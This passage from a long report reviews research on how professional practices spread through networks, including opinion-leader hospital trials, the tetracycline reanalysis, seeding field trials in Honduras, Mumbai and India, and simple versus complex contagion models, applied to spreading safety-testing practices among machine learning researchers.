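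Soumerai and Guadagnoli, who worked on the Minnesota trial, also worked on a trial in 28 hospitals that tried to get surgeons to discuss treatment options with breast cancer patients. The share of women who reported such a discussion rose from 67% to 83% with leaders and from 69% to 87% with feedback alone. Another trial, on how thoroughly hospitals examined lymph nodes in colon cancer, gave both groups a lecture by an outside expert before the local leaders began. Both groups improved by about 15 points, and the leaders added nothing. As in the five-country HIV trial, the help both groups got may have left the leaders little to add, or the local leaders may not have known how to bring about change.

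It is hard to go beyond such guesses because most trials hardly describe what their leaders did. Sixteen of the 24 trials did not report how often leaders dealt with their colleagues. *'It depends'*, an overview of 86 reviews on getting research into clinical practice, calls the Cochrane review's usefulness questionable because, without such details, a hospital cannot learn from it what makes a leader effective.

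*Changing hearts and minds* offers one explanation for the mixed results. By the usual definition, opinion leaders influence people informally, but in many of the trials they taught classes, sent out material and hosted meetings. A good teacher from outside might have been just as effective, but nobody has tested this properly. In *Process evaluation of an effective Antimicrobial Stewardship intervention in hospitalized patients*, interviewees rated local opinion leaders among the most effective parts of a programme on antibiotics, although most of the interviewees were the opinion leaders themselves.

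Some programmes may also have recruited the wrong people. According to *Opinion seeking behaviour of healthcare providers in ambulatory cardiovascular care in Germany*, a doctor whom others follow on one topic will not necessarily lead them on another. Similarly, a researcher whom colleagues consult about training methods may have no influence on how they test for dangerous behaviour.

### The tetracycline study

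The belief that practices spread from doctor to doctor long predates these trials and owes much to a study of tetracycline, an antibiotic that went on sale in the United States in November 1953. The sociologists James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel had interviewers question 228 doctors in four small Illinois cities. Each doctor named up to three colleagues with whom they discussed medical practice and up to three whose advice they sought. The researchers then searched prescription records to find when 125 general practitioners first prescribed the drug.

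The design was unusually good for its time because the researchers had a map of the doctors' ties and a record of adoption that did not depend on anyone's memory. Their book, *Medical Innovation* (1966), became the standard evidence that new practices spread by contagion, meaning that a person becomes more likely to adopt a practice because others have. In *Social Contagion and Innovation* (1987), Burt called the book a sociological classic, but he concluded from his own reanalysis that contagion was not the main reason the drug had spread.

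Van den Bulte and Lilien (2001) argued in *Medical Innovation Revisited* that the apparent contagion in tetracycline prescribing was due to advertising. Lederle, the first company to sell the drug, budgeted to send each doctor in the country 105 mailings in the first year. It also advertised in most medical journals and sent sales representatives to doctors' offices. One representative recalled, "We swamped them with Achromycin" (Lederle's brand name for tetracycline). The drug had fewer side effects than similar drugs and cost the same, so doctors had little reason to wait for a colleague's opinion.

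Advertising is a confounder here, a third factor that can make two things rise together although neither causes the other. Van den Bulte and Lilien use an example from the sociologist Max Weber, in which people in the street put up their umbrellas at the same time because it starts to rain, not because they are influencing each other. If Lederle's campaign reached all the doctors in a city, a doctor and their contacts would start prescribing tetracycline at about the same time, even if they never discussed it. Similarly, a company promoting a new testing tool or a conference asking for safety results could make machine learning researchers seem to influence each other even if they don't.

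To test their argument, they estimated the chance that a doctor who had not yet prescribed the drug would do so in a given month:

chance of adopting = *F*(*a* × doctor's characteristics and advertising + *b* × share of contacts who have adopted).

The function *F* turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1, and *b* measures contagion. If *b* is zero, the number of a doctor's contacts who already prescribe the drug makes no difference. They counted advertising pages in three magazines widely read by doctors, and assumed that a quarter of the accumulated effect wore off each month. They measured exposure to other adopters in four ways, two based on direct ties and two based on doctors in similar positions in the network, who might copy each other out of rivalry.

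Without advertising in the model, all four measures showed contagion. The odds of adopting were two to three times as high for a doctor with the highest exposure as for a doctor with none. With advertising included, none of the four effects was statistically significant, and two became slightly negative. Lederle's advertising was associated with adoption in every version of the model.

The number of colleagues who named a doctor for advice or discussion also did not help to predict adoption once the model accounted for how many journals the doctor received. Van den Bulte and Lilien conclude that opinion leaders adopted early because they read more and looked beyond their own city, not to maintain their status among colleagues.

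The study's origins may explain why the original researchers paid so little attention to marketing. It began as a project for Pfizer, another maker of the drug, which wanted to know whether to keep advertising in a medical journal. The sociologists turned it into a study of how innovations spread. Coleman later recalled that he never saw the four cities.

### What remains of contagion among doctors

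The reanalysis does not prove that advertising sold the drug. Its advertising figures are the same for every doctor in a given month, so anything else that grew over the same period could produce the same result. Among doctors in the same month, those with more adopting contacts were not clearly quicker to adopt. But with only 105 adoptions, the reanalysis could easily have missed a modest effect. One of its four estimates, though not statistically significant, implied that the odds of adopting were about 1.7 times as high for a doctor whose contacts had all adopted. The results also change if the model gives each city and month its own baseline rate of adoption. The doctors' network is then again a statistically significant predictor of adoption, and the advertising effect looks doubtful.

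The doctors' accounts suggest that colleagues mattered late in the decision. Of 87 adopters, 52% first heard of tetracycline from a sales representative and only 10% from a colleague. But colleagues were the most common last source of information before adopting, named by 28% of adopters, while only 5% named a sales representative. Van den Bulte and Lilien concede that their model could miss this pattern, because it does not separate hearing about a drug from deciding to use it.

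Later studies that accounted for marketing from the start still found contagion. Iyengar (2011), in *Opinion Leadership and Social Contagion in New Product Diffusion*, found that its strength depended on how heavily earlier adopters used the product and on whether the recipients saw themselves as opinion leaders. *The Role of Targeted Communication and Contagion in Product Adoption*, a study of doctors in Manhattan, found effects of both marketing and contagion. It estimated the "social multiplier" of marketing at about 11%, meaning that contagion added roughly 11 adoptions for every 100 that marketing produced directly. Neither study was randomised, so other influences that neighbouring doctors shared may account for part of the effect.

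In *Rapid sociometric mapping of community health workers to identify opinion leaders*, Odeny, Petersen and colleagues (2017) still cite the tetracycline study as showing that opinion leaders drove uptake of the drug, 16 years after the reanalysis.

The hospital trials avoid the problem that undermined the tetracycline study, because they assigned opinion leaders to hospitals at random and drug companies had no reason to advertise more to the hospitals that got one. But the trials tested something narrower than contagion. Their leaders had agreed to teach, often for months, and usually taught colleagues in their own hospital. There is fairly good evidence that such teaching changes professional practice by several percentage points, but much weaker evidence that a practice then keeps spreading from one professional to the next without further teaching. The Manhattan figure suggests that this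 extra spread is small.

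## Which people make the best seeds?

The hospital trials typically found their opinion leaders by surveying the staff. Such a survey is easy in one hospital but expensive across a whole research field. Cheaper methods are to pick seeds at random, to ask random people to name a friend and train the friend, or to ask a few people who is good at spreading news. In field trials, named friends and good news-spreaders have usually done somewhat better than random seeds. In the one trial described here that seeded the most connected people, they did no better than random seeds.

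### Why your friends have more friends than you

Friendship nomination means picking random people, asking each to name their contacts, and seeding one of those contacts. It relies on the friendship paradox, the tendency for people's friends to have more friends than they do, on average. Someone with twenty contacts can be named by ten times as many people as someone with two, so well-connected people come up more often.

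To see how large the effect is, suppose we pick a tie at random and look at the person at one end of it. A person with *k* contacts is at the end of *k* ties, so our chance of landing on them is proportional to *k*. If *p*(*k*) is the share of people with *k* contacts, μ the average number of contacts and σ² the variance (the square of the standard deviation), then

expected degree of the contact = Σ *k* × *k* *p*(*k*) / μ = (μ² + σ²) / μ = μ + σ²/μ.

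The second step uses the fact that the average of *k*² equals μ² + σ². In the larger of two seeding trials in Honduras, households had 7.7 close contacts on average, with a standard deviation of 5.2. The formula gives 7.7 + 27.0/7.7, or about 11.2 contacts, which is 1.46 times the average. If everybody had the same number of contacts, σ² would be zero and asking people to name friends would gain nothing. This is nearly the case in a small laboratory where everyone works with everyone else.

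The formula assumes that ties are mutual, that people name their contacts at random rather than picking the closest, and that everybody has at least one contact. It also starts from a random tie, while a programme starts from a random person, which can give a different answer. In a network of one person and four contacts who do not know each other, the average degree is 1.6 and the formula predicts that the people named will average 2.5 contacts. But four of the five people would name the one in the middle, who has four contacts, and the fifth would name somebody with one, so the true average is 3.4. In real communities the formula probably overestimates instead, because popular people tend to befriend each other, which leaves an unpopular person's friends less popular than the formula assumes.

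### Vitamins and chlorine in Honduras

The first field trial of friendship nomination took place in 32 villages in the mountains of Lempira, Honduras, with 5,773 participants. Kim, Hwong and colleagues (2015), in *Social network targeting to maximise population behaviour change*, compared three ways of choosing 5% of the villagers as seeds: at random, by friendship nomination, or by in-degree, taking the people named most often. The nominated friends had 1.4 times the in-degree of the random seeds, and the people named most often had 2.2 times. The ratio of 1.4 is close to what the formula predicts for the later trial's villages.

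The researchers tested each method with two products, multivitamins and chlorine for purifying water, using nine villages per method for each. Every seed got the product, some instruction, and four tickets to give to people outside the household. A villager with a ticket could collect the same product from a local shop for a small fee, and got four more tickets to pass on. The researchers then counted what share of the available tickets villagers redeemed:

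| Seeds | Multivitamin tickets redeemed | Chlorine tickets redeemed |
|---|---|---|
| Named friends | 74.3% | 54.5% |
| Random people | 66.2% | 55.6% |
| Most connected people | 61.0% | 55.9% |

For vitamins, named friends beat random seeds by 8.1 percentage points, and the most connected people did worst. Kim and colleagues suggest that the most connected people mostly knew each other, so they kept reaching the same part of the village. The ticket rule may also have limited them, because a seed with thirty contacts could hand out only four tickets, the same as a seed with five. Named friends worked under the same rule, which suggests that they did better for some reason other than having more contacts. They may have been more persuasive or chosen recipients more carefully.

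The advantage is less certain than the percentages make it look, because they pool all the tickets from only nine villages per method, and tickets from the same village or seed are likely to have the same outcome. In a second analysis that accounted for differences between villages and between people, villagers redeemed the seeds' own tickets at 1.65 times the rate when the seeds were named friends (confidence interval 1.10 to 2.47). For tickets that those villagers then passed on, the ratio was 1.15, which could easily be due to chance. Named friends therefore seem to have been better at reaching their own contacts, but it is unclear whether the advantage extended beyond those contacts.

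The choice of seeds made no difference for chlorine. Kim and colleagues point out that villagers already liked vitamins but found them hard to get, while chlorine was cheap and they knew it as laundry bleach. Using it to treat drinking water meant learning several steps and changing a habit, and people may need to see several others do that before they try it. A safety benchmark is more like chlorine than vitamins because it is easy to get but takes work to use.

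### The larger Honduras trial

*Induction of social contagion for diverse outcomes in structured experiments* (Airoldi and Christakis, 2024) reports the results of the much bigger test that Shakya and colleagues had planned, with 24,702 people in 176 villages in Copán. The researchers varied how many households in a village got the 22 months of counselling (none, 5%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 50%, 75% or all) and whether they chose those households at random or by friendship nomination. Two years after the first survey, they measured 117 outcomes (68 about knowledge, 5 about attitudes and 44 about practices) among all participants, whether or not an educator had visited them.

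The counselling clearly changed 33 of the 117 outcomes in the households that received it. The researchers also found spillover to other households for 18 outcomes. At the usual 5% level, about six of 117 would show an effect by chance, so some of the spillover is probably real. But the count depends on the analysis, and the same paper also reports spillover for 49 outcomes, only 13 of which also had a direct effect. People seem unlikely to pick up a practice from neighbours whom the counselling had not changed, so either the trial missed many direct effects or some of the 49 are false positives.

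Airoldi and Christakis compared random selection with friendship nomination by calculating what share of a village's households a programme would have to counsel to get a result statistically indistinguishable from counselling the whole village. For the belief that a father should go with the mother to prenatal appointments, the share was 39% with random selection and 32% with friendship nomination. Friendship nomination was more efficient for 34 of the 117 outcomes, and the share it needed was on average 7.4 percentage points lower (confidence interval 5.1 to 9.7), or about four households in an average village of 57.

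This yardstick makes both methods look better than they are. For 84 outcomes, counselling had no clear effect even on the households that got it, so matching a fully counselled village on those outcomes is weak evidence that a method works. A small programme also looks as good as a large one where nearly everybody already agrees. In the fully counselled villages, 98.7% of people thought a woman should be at least 18 when she has her first child, and the figure was almost the same where 32% of households were counselled, whichever method was used to choose them.

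These results count every household the researchers assigned to counselling, even if it received few visits. When only households that received at least 15 of the 22 planned visits count as counselled, friendship nomination is more efficient for 93 outcomes instead of 34, but the average saving falls from 7.4% to 2.89%, or fewer than two households per village. Among the 33 outcomes that counselling changed directly, friendship nomination is more efficient for 27 instead of 12, but the saving falls from 12.3% to 5.0%.

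Part of the fall may be arithmetic. If only half of the assigned households got enough visits, an 8-point gap between the shares assigned to counselling would be a 4-point gap between the shares that received it. The extra wins could arise if educators completed fewer visits in the friendship-nomination villages, because those villages would then have reached the same result with less counselling than the assigned shares imply. But the second analysis is also more prone to bias. The researchers assigned households at random, whereas the households helped decide whether to complete 15 visits, and keen households may differ from the rest in other ways.

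Both averages probably overstate the benefit of friendship nomination, because they seem to cover only the outcomes on which it did better. For households without counselling, Airoldi and Christakis report a saving of 3.26% over the 87 outcomes where friendship nomination did better, but 1.47% over all 113 that they analysed.

A programme for machine learning researchers might do slightly better than these averages. Most of the advantage of friendship nomination came in villages where only 5% or 10% of households received counselling, and a safety programme would probably also start with a small share of the field. But friendship nomination helped most with outcomes that were easy to change, and getting researchers to adopt a new testing routine probably isn't easy.

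### Training friends in pairs

One awkward feature of friendship nomination is that the programme asks someone for a name and then offers the benefit only to the person named. Alexander, Forastiere and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms for seeding social networks*, tried to avoid this by seeding both. They worked with 2,491 female heads of household in 50 residential buildings in Mumbai, promoting salt with added iron to prevent anaemia. In 30 of the buildings, they taught a fifth of the women about the salt and gave out coupons for it. The seeds were random women, named friends, or pairs of a random woman and her friend. The total number of seeds stayed the same, so the pair method began with half as many random women.

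| Seeds | Redeemed a coupon | Bought the salt in the past four months |
|---|---|---|
| Named friends | 13.6% | 21.1% |
| Pairs | 11.2% | 21.7% |
| Random women | 9.1% | 12.7% |
| None | 0% | 6.7% |

Both methods look much better than random seeds, but the lead over random seeds was statistically significant only on coupons for named friends and only on purchases for pairs. The two methods did not differ significantly from each other on either measure.

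Buildings seeded with named friends had higher coupon use mostly because the seeds themselves redeemed coupons. In those buildings, 13.6% of women redeemed one, and seeds accounted for 11.9 of those percentage points. Alexander's team suspect that asking for friends may also find people who are more open to new things, which would raise the direct effect but not spillover. The team's adjusted estimate does show spillover, with coupon use among the other women 4.3 points higher than in the buildings with random seeds. But only about 2% of those women redeemed a coupon, so the estimate is hard to reconcile with the raw figures.

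The pair method led more untaught women to buy the salt than the friend method did. In the pair buildings, 21.7% bought the salt, and untaught women made up 14.6 points of that. In the friend buildings, 21.1% bought it, and untaught women made up 8.4 points. Purchases in the buildings without seeds suggest that about 5 points of each would have happened anyway. The women reported their own purchases, so some may have claimed to have bought the salt to please the interviewers. Still, the pair method would be easy to copy in machine learning, where a trainer could invite a randomly chosen researcher and ask them to bring a colleague.

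### People who are good at spreading news

A programme can ask people who in their community is good at passing things on, instead of asking about their own friends. *Using Gossips to Spread Information* (Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues, 2019) calls such people "gossips" and reports two trials in India that tested them as seeds.

In the first trial, researchers told three or five households in each of 213 villages in Karnataka about a free raffle for cash and mobile phones, and asked them to spread the news. Villagers could enter by calling a number, and one person's entry did not reduce anyone else's chances, so there was no reason to keep the raffle secret. Villages produced 8.1 calls on average when the seeds were chosen at random, 11.7 when they were gossips, and 6.9 when they were respected elders.

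The difference between gossips and random seeds was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.19, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in five). The paper's better-known figure of a 65% increase compares villages where at least one seed happened to be a gossip with villages where none was. That comparison makes sense because random selection sometimes picks a gossip, but it relies on a statistical adjustment for how many gossips each village had. A few villages also strongly influence the averages, since half of all villages made three calls or fewer. The researchers left out one village with 106 calls, where a seed had put up posters.

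Because a raffle needs no persuasion, the second trial dealt with a more serious matter, getting children vaccinated, in 521 villages in the state of Haryana. The researchers randomly assigned the villages to four groups. In the first three, they asked 17 households per village to name people who spread news widely, people who are trusted, or people who are both, with a different question for each group. They then recruited the six people named most often in each village as seeds. In the fourth group, they recruited six random heads of households per village. Every month for a year, all the seeds got a text message and a phone call reminding them to tell others about the vaccination camps.

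With random seeds, 18.1 children came to the average monthly camp. With gossips, 4.9 more came (*p* = 0.05), an increase of 27% according to the paper's introduction and 22% according to its summary. Trusted people brought in 1.8 more children than random seeds, and trusted gossips brought in 2.4 more, but neither increase was clearly different from zero or from the increase with gossips. A report on the whole Haryana programme by 3ie (2020), which supports evaluations of development projects, also lists gossips among the parts that worked.

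This is the strongest evidence in the section for choosing seeds carefully, because the outcome was actual vaccinations in clinic records and the gain lasted all year. It also casts a little doubt on the idea of opinion leaders. The elders and the trusted villagers fit the definition best, since others follow their advice, but neither group clearly outperformed people picked at random. The researchers suggest that elders may have thought the raffle beneath them, but that can't explain the result in the vaccination trial.

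It is surprising that villagers can identify good spreaders at all. Banerjee and colleagues cite a 2017 study of villages in Karnataka, by Breza, Chandrasekhar and Tahbaz-Salehi, in which 47% of people could not even guess whether two others in their village had a tie. Banerjee's team propose that people don't need to know the network, because they can simply notice whose news keeps reaching them. Their measure of a good spreader is diffusion centrality, the expected number of times that people hear a piece of news that starts with a given person. If *w* is a table of the chances that each person passes news to each other person, and news travels for *T* rounds, then

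diffusion centrality = (*w* + *w*² + … + *w*ᵀ) · 1,

where multiplying by 1, a column of ones, adds up the hearings across everybody in the network.

With a single round, this measure depends only on a person's own contacts, but more rounds can change the ranking considerably. Suppose each person passes news to each contact with a chance of one half. Anna has five contacts who know nobody else, and Ben has three contacts who each know ten other people. After one round, Anna's news has reached 2.5 people on average and Ben's 1.5. In the second round, Ben's news is heard another 7.5 times on average, while Anna's goes no further (ignoring news that comes back to the sender). Banerjee's team prove that if news circulates for long enough, anybody who counts how often they hear news from each person will rank those people correctly.

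The proof shows only that villagers could learn this way. In 33 villages with full network maps, the people named were central by this measure, even after accounting for their status and number of friends. But in the raffle trial, villages with a gossip among the seeds still made more calls after the researchers accounted for centrality. Villagers may also be naming people who like to talk or whom others listen to, which a map of ties would not show.

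It is less clear that the question would work among machine learning researchers. In an earlier version of the paper, Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues (2017) warn that their evidence comes from communities of about a thousand people and that naming central people may not work in networks of hundreds of thousands. In the 2019 version, they also cite research showing that people in a university department or research centre often do not know what their colleagues work on. A trainer would do better to ask the question within one company, university or research community than across the whole field.

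### Would a few more random seeds do as well?

These trials were designed mainly to compare different kinds of seeds, but a programme could also spend its money on more seeds instead of better ones. A 2018 draft of *Just a Few Seeds More* (Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi) cites an estimate that mapping the networks of 120 Indian villages would cost about $190,000 and take more than eight months. That is nearly $1,600 per village, which would pay for many conversations with extra seeds.

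*Just a Few Seeds More* (Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi, 2025) argues that mapping a network to choose seeds is usually not worth it under one standard model of how news spreads. In this model, each person who hears the news has one chance to tell each contact and succeeds with a fixed probability. The paper shows that either a few more seeds chosen at random spread the news further than the best possible seeds would, or even the best seeds don't spread it far.

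We can see why by deciding in advance which ties the news would travel along and erasing all the others. What remains is a set of separate clusters, and a seed informs everybody in its own cluster and nobody else. In a wide range of large networks, there is either one giant cluster or none. Suppose there is one, containing a share α of the population. The best seed is certain to be in it. A random seed misses it with probability 1 − α, and *n* random seeds all miss it with probability (1 − α)ⁿ. On average, random seeding therefore achieves about

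1 − (1 − α)ⁿ

of the best possible spread. If the giant cluster contains 40% of people, five random seeds achieve 92% of the best result and ten achieve more than 99%. If there is no giant cluster, a handful of seeds reaches almost nobody in a large network, however well the programme chooses them. It should then doubt word of mouth itself before it pays for a map.

The argument holds even when some people are highly connected, because random seeds are likely to know them. In the draft's example, one person is connected to everybody, there are no other ties, and each tie has a one-half chance of passing on the news. Seeding the person in the centre informs about half the population. A single random seed informs about a quarter, because half the time the news never reaches the centre. But with five random seeds, the news reaches the centre 97% of the time, and the result is almost as good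 as seeding the centre.

Simulations on real networks gave similar results. In a model fitted to the spread of microfinance in Indian villages, 11 random seeds did nearly as well as 10 central ones. Among Chinese rice farmers, six random seeds did nearly as well as five central ones. *Phase Transition in the Maximal Influence Problem* (2017) found that careful selection clearly beats random selection only in a narrow range of conditions, near the threshold for news to spread widely.

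The larger Honduras trial is consistent with this. Akbarpour and colleagues recommend reporting how many extra seeds a cruder method would need, and in this trial it would have needed two to four more households in an average village. Friendship nomination still makes sense for an advantage this small because it takes only one extra question per seed, but a full map of the network would be hard to justify.

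Banerjee's team object that the argument depends on conditions their villages did not meet. One contact must be enough to make a person adopt, the network must be dense enough for a giant cluster, people must keep talking for long enough, and there must be plenty of seeds. They cite another part of the Haryana programme, which sent text reminders to an average of 34 or 68 families per village. The reminders had no detectable effect on vaccinations, although their recipients far outnumbered the six gossips. This is a weak test, because the messages reminded parents about their own child's next vaccine and did not ask them to spread the word. In the raffle trial, which is a fairer test, villages with five seeds did not produce significantly more calls than villages with three, but the number of calls varied so much that the trial could have missed a real difference.

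Both sides agree that if people adopt only after several of their contacts have, a few extra random seeds are a poor substitute for well-placed ones. *Behavioral Communities and the Atomic Structure of Networks* (2017) reports simulations of this kind of spread in which choosing seeds by a rule based on the network's structure achieved around 80% of the best possible result, and choosing them at random achieved about 50%.

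The trade-off between mapping the network and adding seeds also differs in machine learning. Organisers can draw a rough map from co-authorship with very little money or effort, but each extra seed may need several days of training and time away from research. An organiser who can train only ten people has more reason to choose them well than one who can send a hundred people a short tutorial.

A programme can also choose seeds using only partial information about the network. In *Seeding a Simple Contagion*, Sadler (2025) proposes sorting people into a few broad categories, estimating how many new adopters an average seed in each would produce, and seeding the category with the highest estimate. For AI researchers, the categories might be doctoral students, professors and company engineers, and a sample survey might be enough to estimate the ties among them.

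In *Seeding with Costly Network Information*, Eckles, Esfandiari and colleagues (2019) suggest watching a few trial runs before choosing seeds. A programme could give random people traceable coupons to pass on, see who ends up using them, and infer from the overlaps who would make good seeds. Their method guarantees about 63% of the best possible spread, minus a small error, which is about what standard methods guarantee with a full map of the network. But the number of trial runs needed grows roughly with the square of the number of seeds, so a programme that wants many seeds might find it cheaper to train a few extra people instead.

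Eckles's team also point out that friendship nomination has no comparable guarantee, and that some field results have been less encouraging than those of the first Honduras trial. *Evaluating stochastic seeding strategies in networks* adds that the large field experiments have given only imprecise estimates of how the methods compare. Most of the trials described here likewise had wide margins of error or significant results on only some of their measures.

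*Integrating behavioural experimental findings into dynamical models to inform social change interventions* contrasts choosing seeds for their position in the network with choosing the people most ready to change, on the theory that these people will adopt early and give the practice some momentum. Readiness also matters because people can refuse to be seeds. In Haryana, about 18% of those approached refused, and the researchers did not replace them.

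### When people wonder who else knows

So far, the main obstacle to adopting a practice has been that people haven't heard of it. But some practices are worth adopting only if others adopt them too. In *Spreading Information via Social Networks*, Awaya and Krishna (2024) study people who consider this before they act, and find that in some networks the choice of seed makes no difference.

Their example has three people in a line, each deciding whether to adopt a new technology at a cost *c*. Each person gains 1 from adopting, but only if the technology works and all three adopt. An organiser who knows that it works tells one person, who passes the message along. Each message gets lost with a small probability ε. If the technology doesn't work, the organiser sends nothing. Lost messages are rare, so somebody who hears nothing will conclude that the technology probably doesn't work and won't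 adopt it.

Suppose the organiser tells the person at one end of the line. That person then knows the technology works, but the message will reach the other two only with probability (1 − ε)², so adopting is worthwhile only if *c* is no higher than that. If one message in ten gets lost, the limit is 0.9² = 0.81. At a cost of 0.80, everybody who hears the message is willing to adopt, and all three do so 73% of the time (0.9³). At a cost of 0.85, the first person won't adopt. The others can work this out, so nobody adopts, even if all three have heard the message.

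Telling the person in the middle works no better, even though the message has less far to travel. That person also needs two messages to get through, so the limit is still 0.81 and the chance that all three adopt is still 73%. Sending a separate message to each person gives the same numbers. Direct messages inform people more reliably, but someone who receives a message passed down the line also learns that the people before them know. Awaya and Krishna prove that these two effects cancel out in every network without cycles, meaning one where no chain of ties leads back to its starting point.

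The result assumes a network with one seed and no cycles, but real networks are full of cycles because two friends of the same person are often friends with each other. Awaya and Krishna give examples where a cycle lowers adoption, where one seed works better than several, and where picking the seed at random helps, so their result doesn't justify choosing seeds carelessly. It also applies to some safety practices more than others. Red-teaming can find a model's faults whether or not other researchers do it, but a benchmark score is much more useful when other teams publish theirs.

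For practices of that second kind, a programme may gain more by telling people who else has heard than by finding better seeds. Awaya and Krishna describe an experiment in India in which voters got text messages about candidates' criminal records. Messages with only the records had almost no effect on the vote, but about 3% of the vote shifted when the messages also mentioned that other voters were getting the same text.

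## Is one adopting colleague enough, or are several needed?

The case for a few extra random seeds assumes that one adopting contact is enough to persuade a person to adopt. That is plausible for news of a raffle, but less so for a practice that takes days of work or might annoy a manager. If people wait until several of their contacts have adopted, seeds who are too far apart in the network may persuade nobody, even if each has many contacts.

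### Two models of how practices spread

A practice spreads by simple contagion when one adopting contact can be enough for a person to adopt it, and by complex contagion when a person adopts it only after several contacts have. In complex contagion, a person's threshold is the number or share of their contacts who must adopt first. Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos (2003) set out a standard model of each in *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network*.

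The independent cascade model is the one behind Akbarpour's argument for random seeds, except that the chance of success can differ between ties. In each round, every new adopter *v* tries once to persuade each contact *w* who has not yet adopted, and succeeds with probability *p*(*v*, *w*). The process stops when a round brings no new adopters. If every probability is *p*, somebody with *k* adopting contacts adopts with probability

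1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If each adopting contact independently has a 20% chance of persuading a researcher, the researcher's chance of adopting is 20% with one such contact, 36% with two and 49% with three. Each extra contact helps only by adding another chance of the same size. Finding that adopters tend to have several adopting contacts therefore doesn't show that they needed several.

In the linear threshold model, each contact *w* has a weight *b*(*v*, *w*) in person *v*'s decision. The weights add up to at most 1, and *v* has a threshold θ(*v*) between 0 and 1. Person *v* adopts as soon as

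Σ *b*(*v*, *w*) ≥ θ(*v*),

where the sum covers only the contacts who have adopted. Suppose a researcher gives each of four colleagues a weight of 0.25 and has a threshold of 0.5. The first colleague to adopt has no effect on her, and the second makes her certain to adopt.

Kempe and colleagues draw each person's threshold at random because nobody knows the real ones. On average, seeds then have diminishing returns, as they do in the independent cascade model, so standard methods that pick seeds one at a time can guarantee about 63% of the best possible spread. The guarantee fails if everybody has the same fixed threshold, such as half of their contacts. Two seeds can then spread adoption widely together even if neither would spread it alone, and a method that picks seeds one at a time will miss such pairs.

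### Why people may wait for a second adopter

One reason to wait is that learning about a practice takes effort. Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues (2021), in *Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?*, model farmers who must spend time to learn about a new technology and may embarrass themselves by asking. In the model, a farmer asks only when she expects that enough of her contacts know about the technology for their combined evidence to change her mind.

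An invented example shows how this produces a threshold. A researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that a new safety test is worth the trouble, and she will run it if her estimate reaches 60%. Colleagues who have tried the test judge it correctly 70% of the time. One favourable verdict raises her estimate to 50%, and a second, independent one raises it to 70%. If only one colleague has tried the test, his verdict alone cannot persuade her, so she has no reason to ask him. If colleagues were right 90% of the time, a single favourable verdict would raise her estimate to 79%, so one colleague would be enough.

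A researcher should therefore need to see more colleagues adopt a practice before she does if it is hard to judge or promises little benefit. Closely connected colleagues can also be a weak source of advice, because two people who ran a test together on the same model give her hardly more evidence than one.

An experiment with 399 people supports the prediction. Lazzaro, Mariani and colleagues (2026), in *What shifts threshold distributions in social contagions?*, offered them a choice between a sure 100 points and a draw from an urn of 40 balls, where a blue ball was worth 300 points and an orange one nothing. Participants said whether they would draw if none, one, two, three or all of four other participants did. When 90% of the balls were blue, people willing to draw at all needed an average of 0.30 others to do so first. That average rose to 1.59 when the colours of half the balls were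 hidden, and to 1.83 when all the colours were visible but only half the balls were blue.

In that last case everybody knew the exact odds, so they could learn nothing about the odds from other people's choices, yet many participants still waited. They may have been close to indifferent or wanted to do what others did. Thresholds also varied widely between people. With half the colours hidden, 36% of participants needed at most one other person. So the same practice can spread by simple contagion through some people but need reinforcement to reach others.

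These were private bets for small sums, so they didn't involve the social risk of going first. An engineer who is the only one asking to delay a release may be seen as a nuisance, but that is less likely once three others have asked and the view is common.

### Thirty researchers in a ring

Suppose 30 researchers are arranged in a ring, each with ties to the two nearest people on each side. A trainer can train two of them, either on opposite sides of the ring or next to each other. Everyone else adopts safety evaluation once enough of their four contacts have.

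| Adopting contacts needed | Seeds on opposite sides | Seeds next to each other |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reach everyone in 4 rounds | Reach everyone in 7 rounds |
| 2 | Reach nobody | Reach everyone in 14 rounds |

When one contact is enough, each seed wins over two people on each side in the first round, and those people win over the next two. Seeds placed opposite each other leave two gaps of 14 people, while adjacent seeds leave one gap of 28. Each gap shrinks by four people per round.

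When people need two adopting contacts before they adopt, seeds on opposite sides of the ring fail because nobody has ties to both. If the seeds are adjacent, the person on either side of the pair has ties to both and adopts. The next person along then has two adopting contacts, so the practice spreads by one person on each side per round. Adding a second seed next to the first therefore brings in 28 other people, none of whom a single seed would have persuaded.

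Two seeds chosen at random are unlikely to form a working pair. The second has to be within four places of the first, and in a ring of 30 only 8 of the other 29 positions (28%) are that close. Choosing five seeds at random raises the chance of including a working pair to more than 99% in a ring of 30, but to only 24% in a ring of 300.

A programme should therefore spread its seeds across many groups to pass on news, but concentrate them in a few groups to spread a demanding practice. With ten places on a course, it might invite one person from each of ten laboratories to hear about a new test suite, but five people from each of two laboratories to learn a method that their colleagues will resist. It can form small clusters without mapping the network by training people together with a friend, as in the Mumbai salt trial.

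Clustering has limits too. If people in the ring need three adopting contacts before they adopt, even training 20 neighbouring seeds would persuade nobody else, because the next person along has ties to only two of them.

### Experiments with clustered contacts and seeds

The best-known test of these ideas is *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment* (Centola, 2010). Centola recruited 1,528 people from health websites, gave each of them six or eight anonymous "health buddies", and randomly assigned them to two kinds of network. In the clustered networks, a person's buddies were often each other's buddies, much as in the ring. In the random networks, everyone had the same number of buddies, but the buddies seldom had ties to each other. Each network started with one randomly chosen seed. Whenever someone registered for a new health forum, their buddies got a message inviting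 them to join.

After three weeks, an average of 54% of members had registered in the clustered networks, compared with 38% in the random networks. Registration also spread more than four times as fast in the clustered networks. A second message made people significantly more likely to register, and a third added a smaller gain.

Advertising confounded the tetracycline study but could not have affected this experiment, because nobody outside it knew about the forum. Hearing from more than one adopting contact seems to have made people more likely to join, but it doesn't seem to have been essential. Each network had a single seed, so the first recruits must have registered after one message.

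Reinforcement may also affect whether people keep using something. Fewer than 15% of those who registered after one message ever returned to the forum, compared with more than 30% after two messages and 40% after three. This evidence is weaker, because people who received more messages probably joined later, when other members had added more to the forum. Centola expects reinforcement to matter more for difficult behaviours than for registering on a website, but the experiment did not test a difficult behaviour.

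A trial in Malawi tested how to spread pit planting, a way of growing maize in shallow pits that hold water. The method raised trained farmers' yields by 44%, but digging the pits takes a lot of labour at first. Beaman and colleagues had government advisers train two farmers in each of 200 villages. In 50 villages, the advisers chose the farmers as usual. In the others, the researchers chose the pair that spread the method best in simulations.

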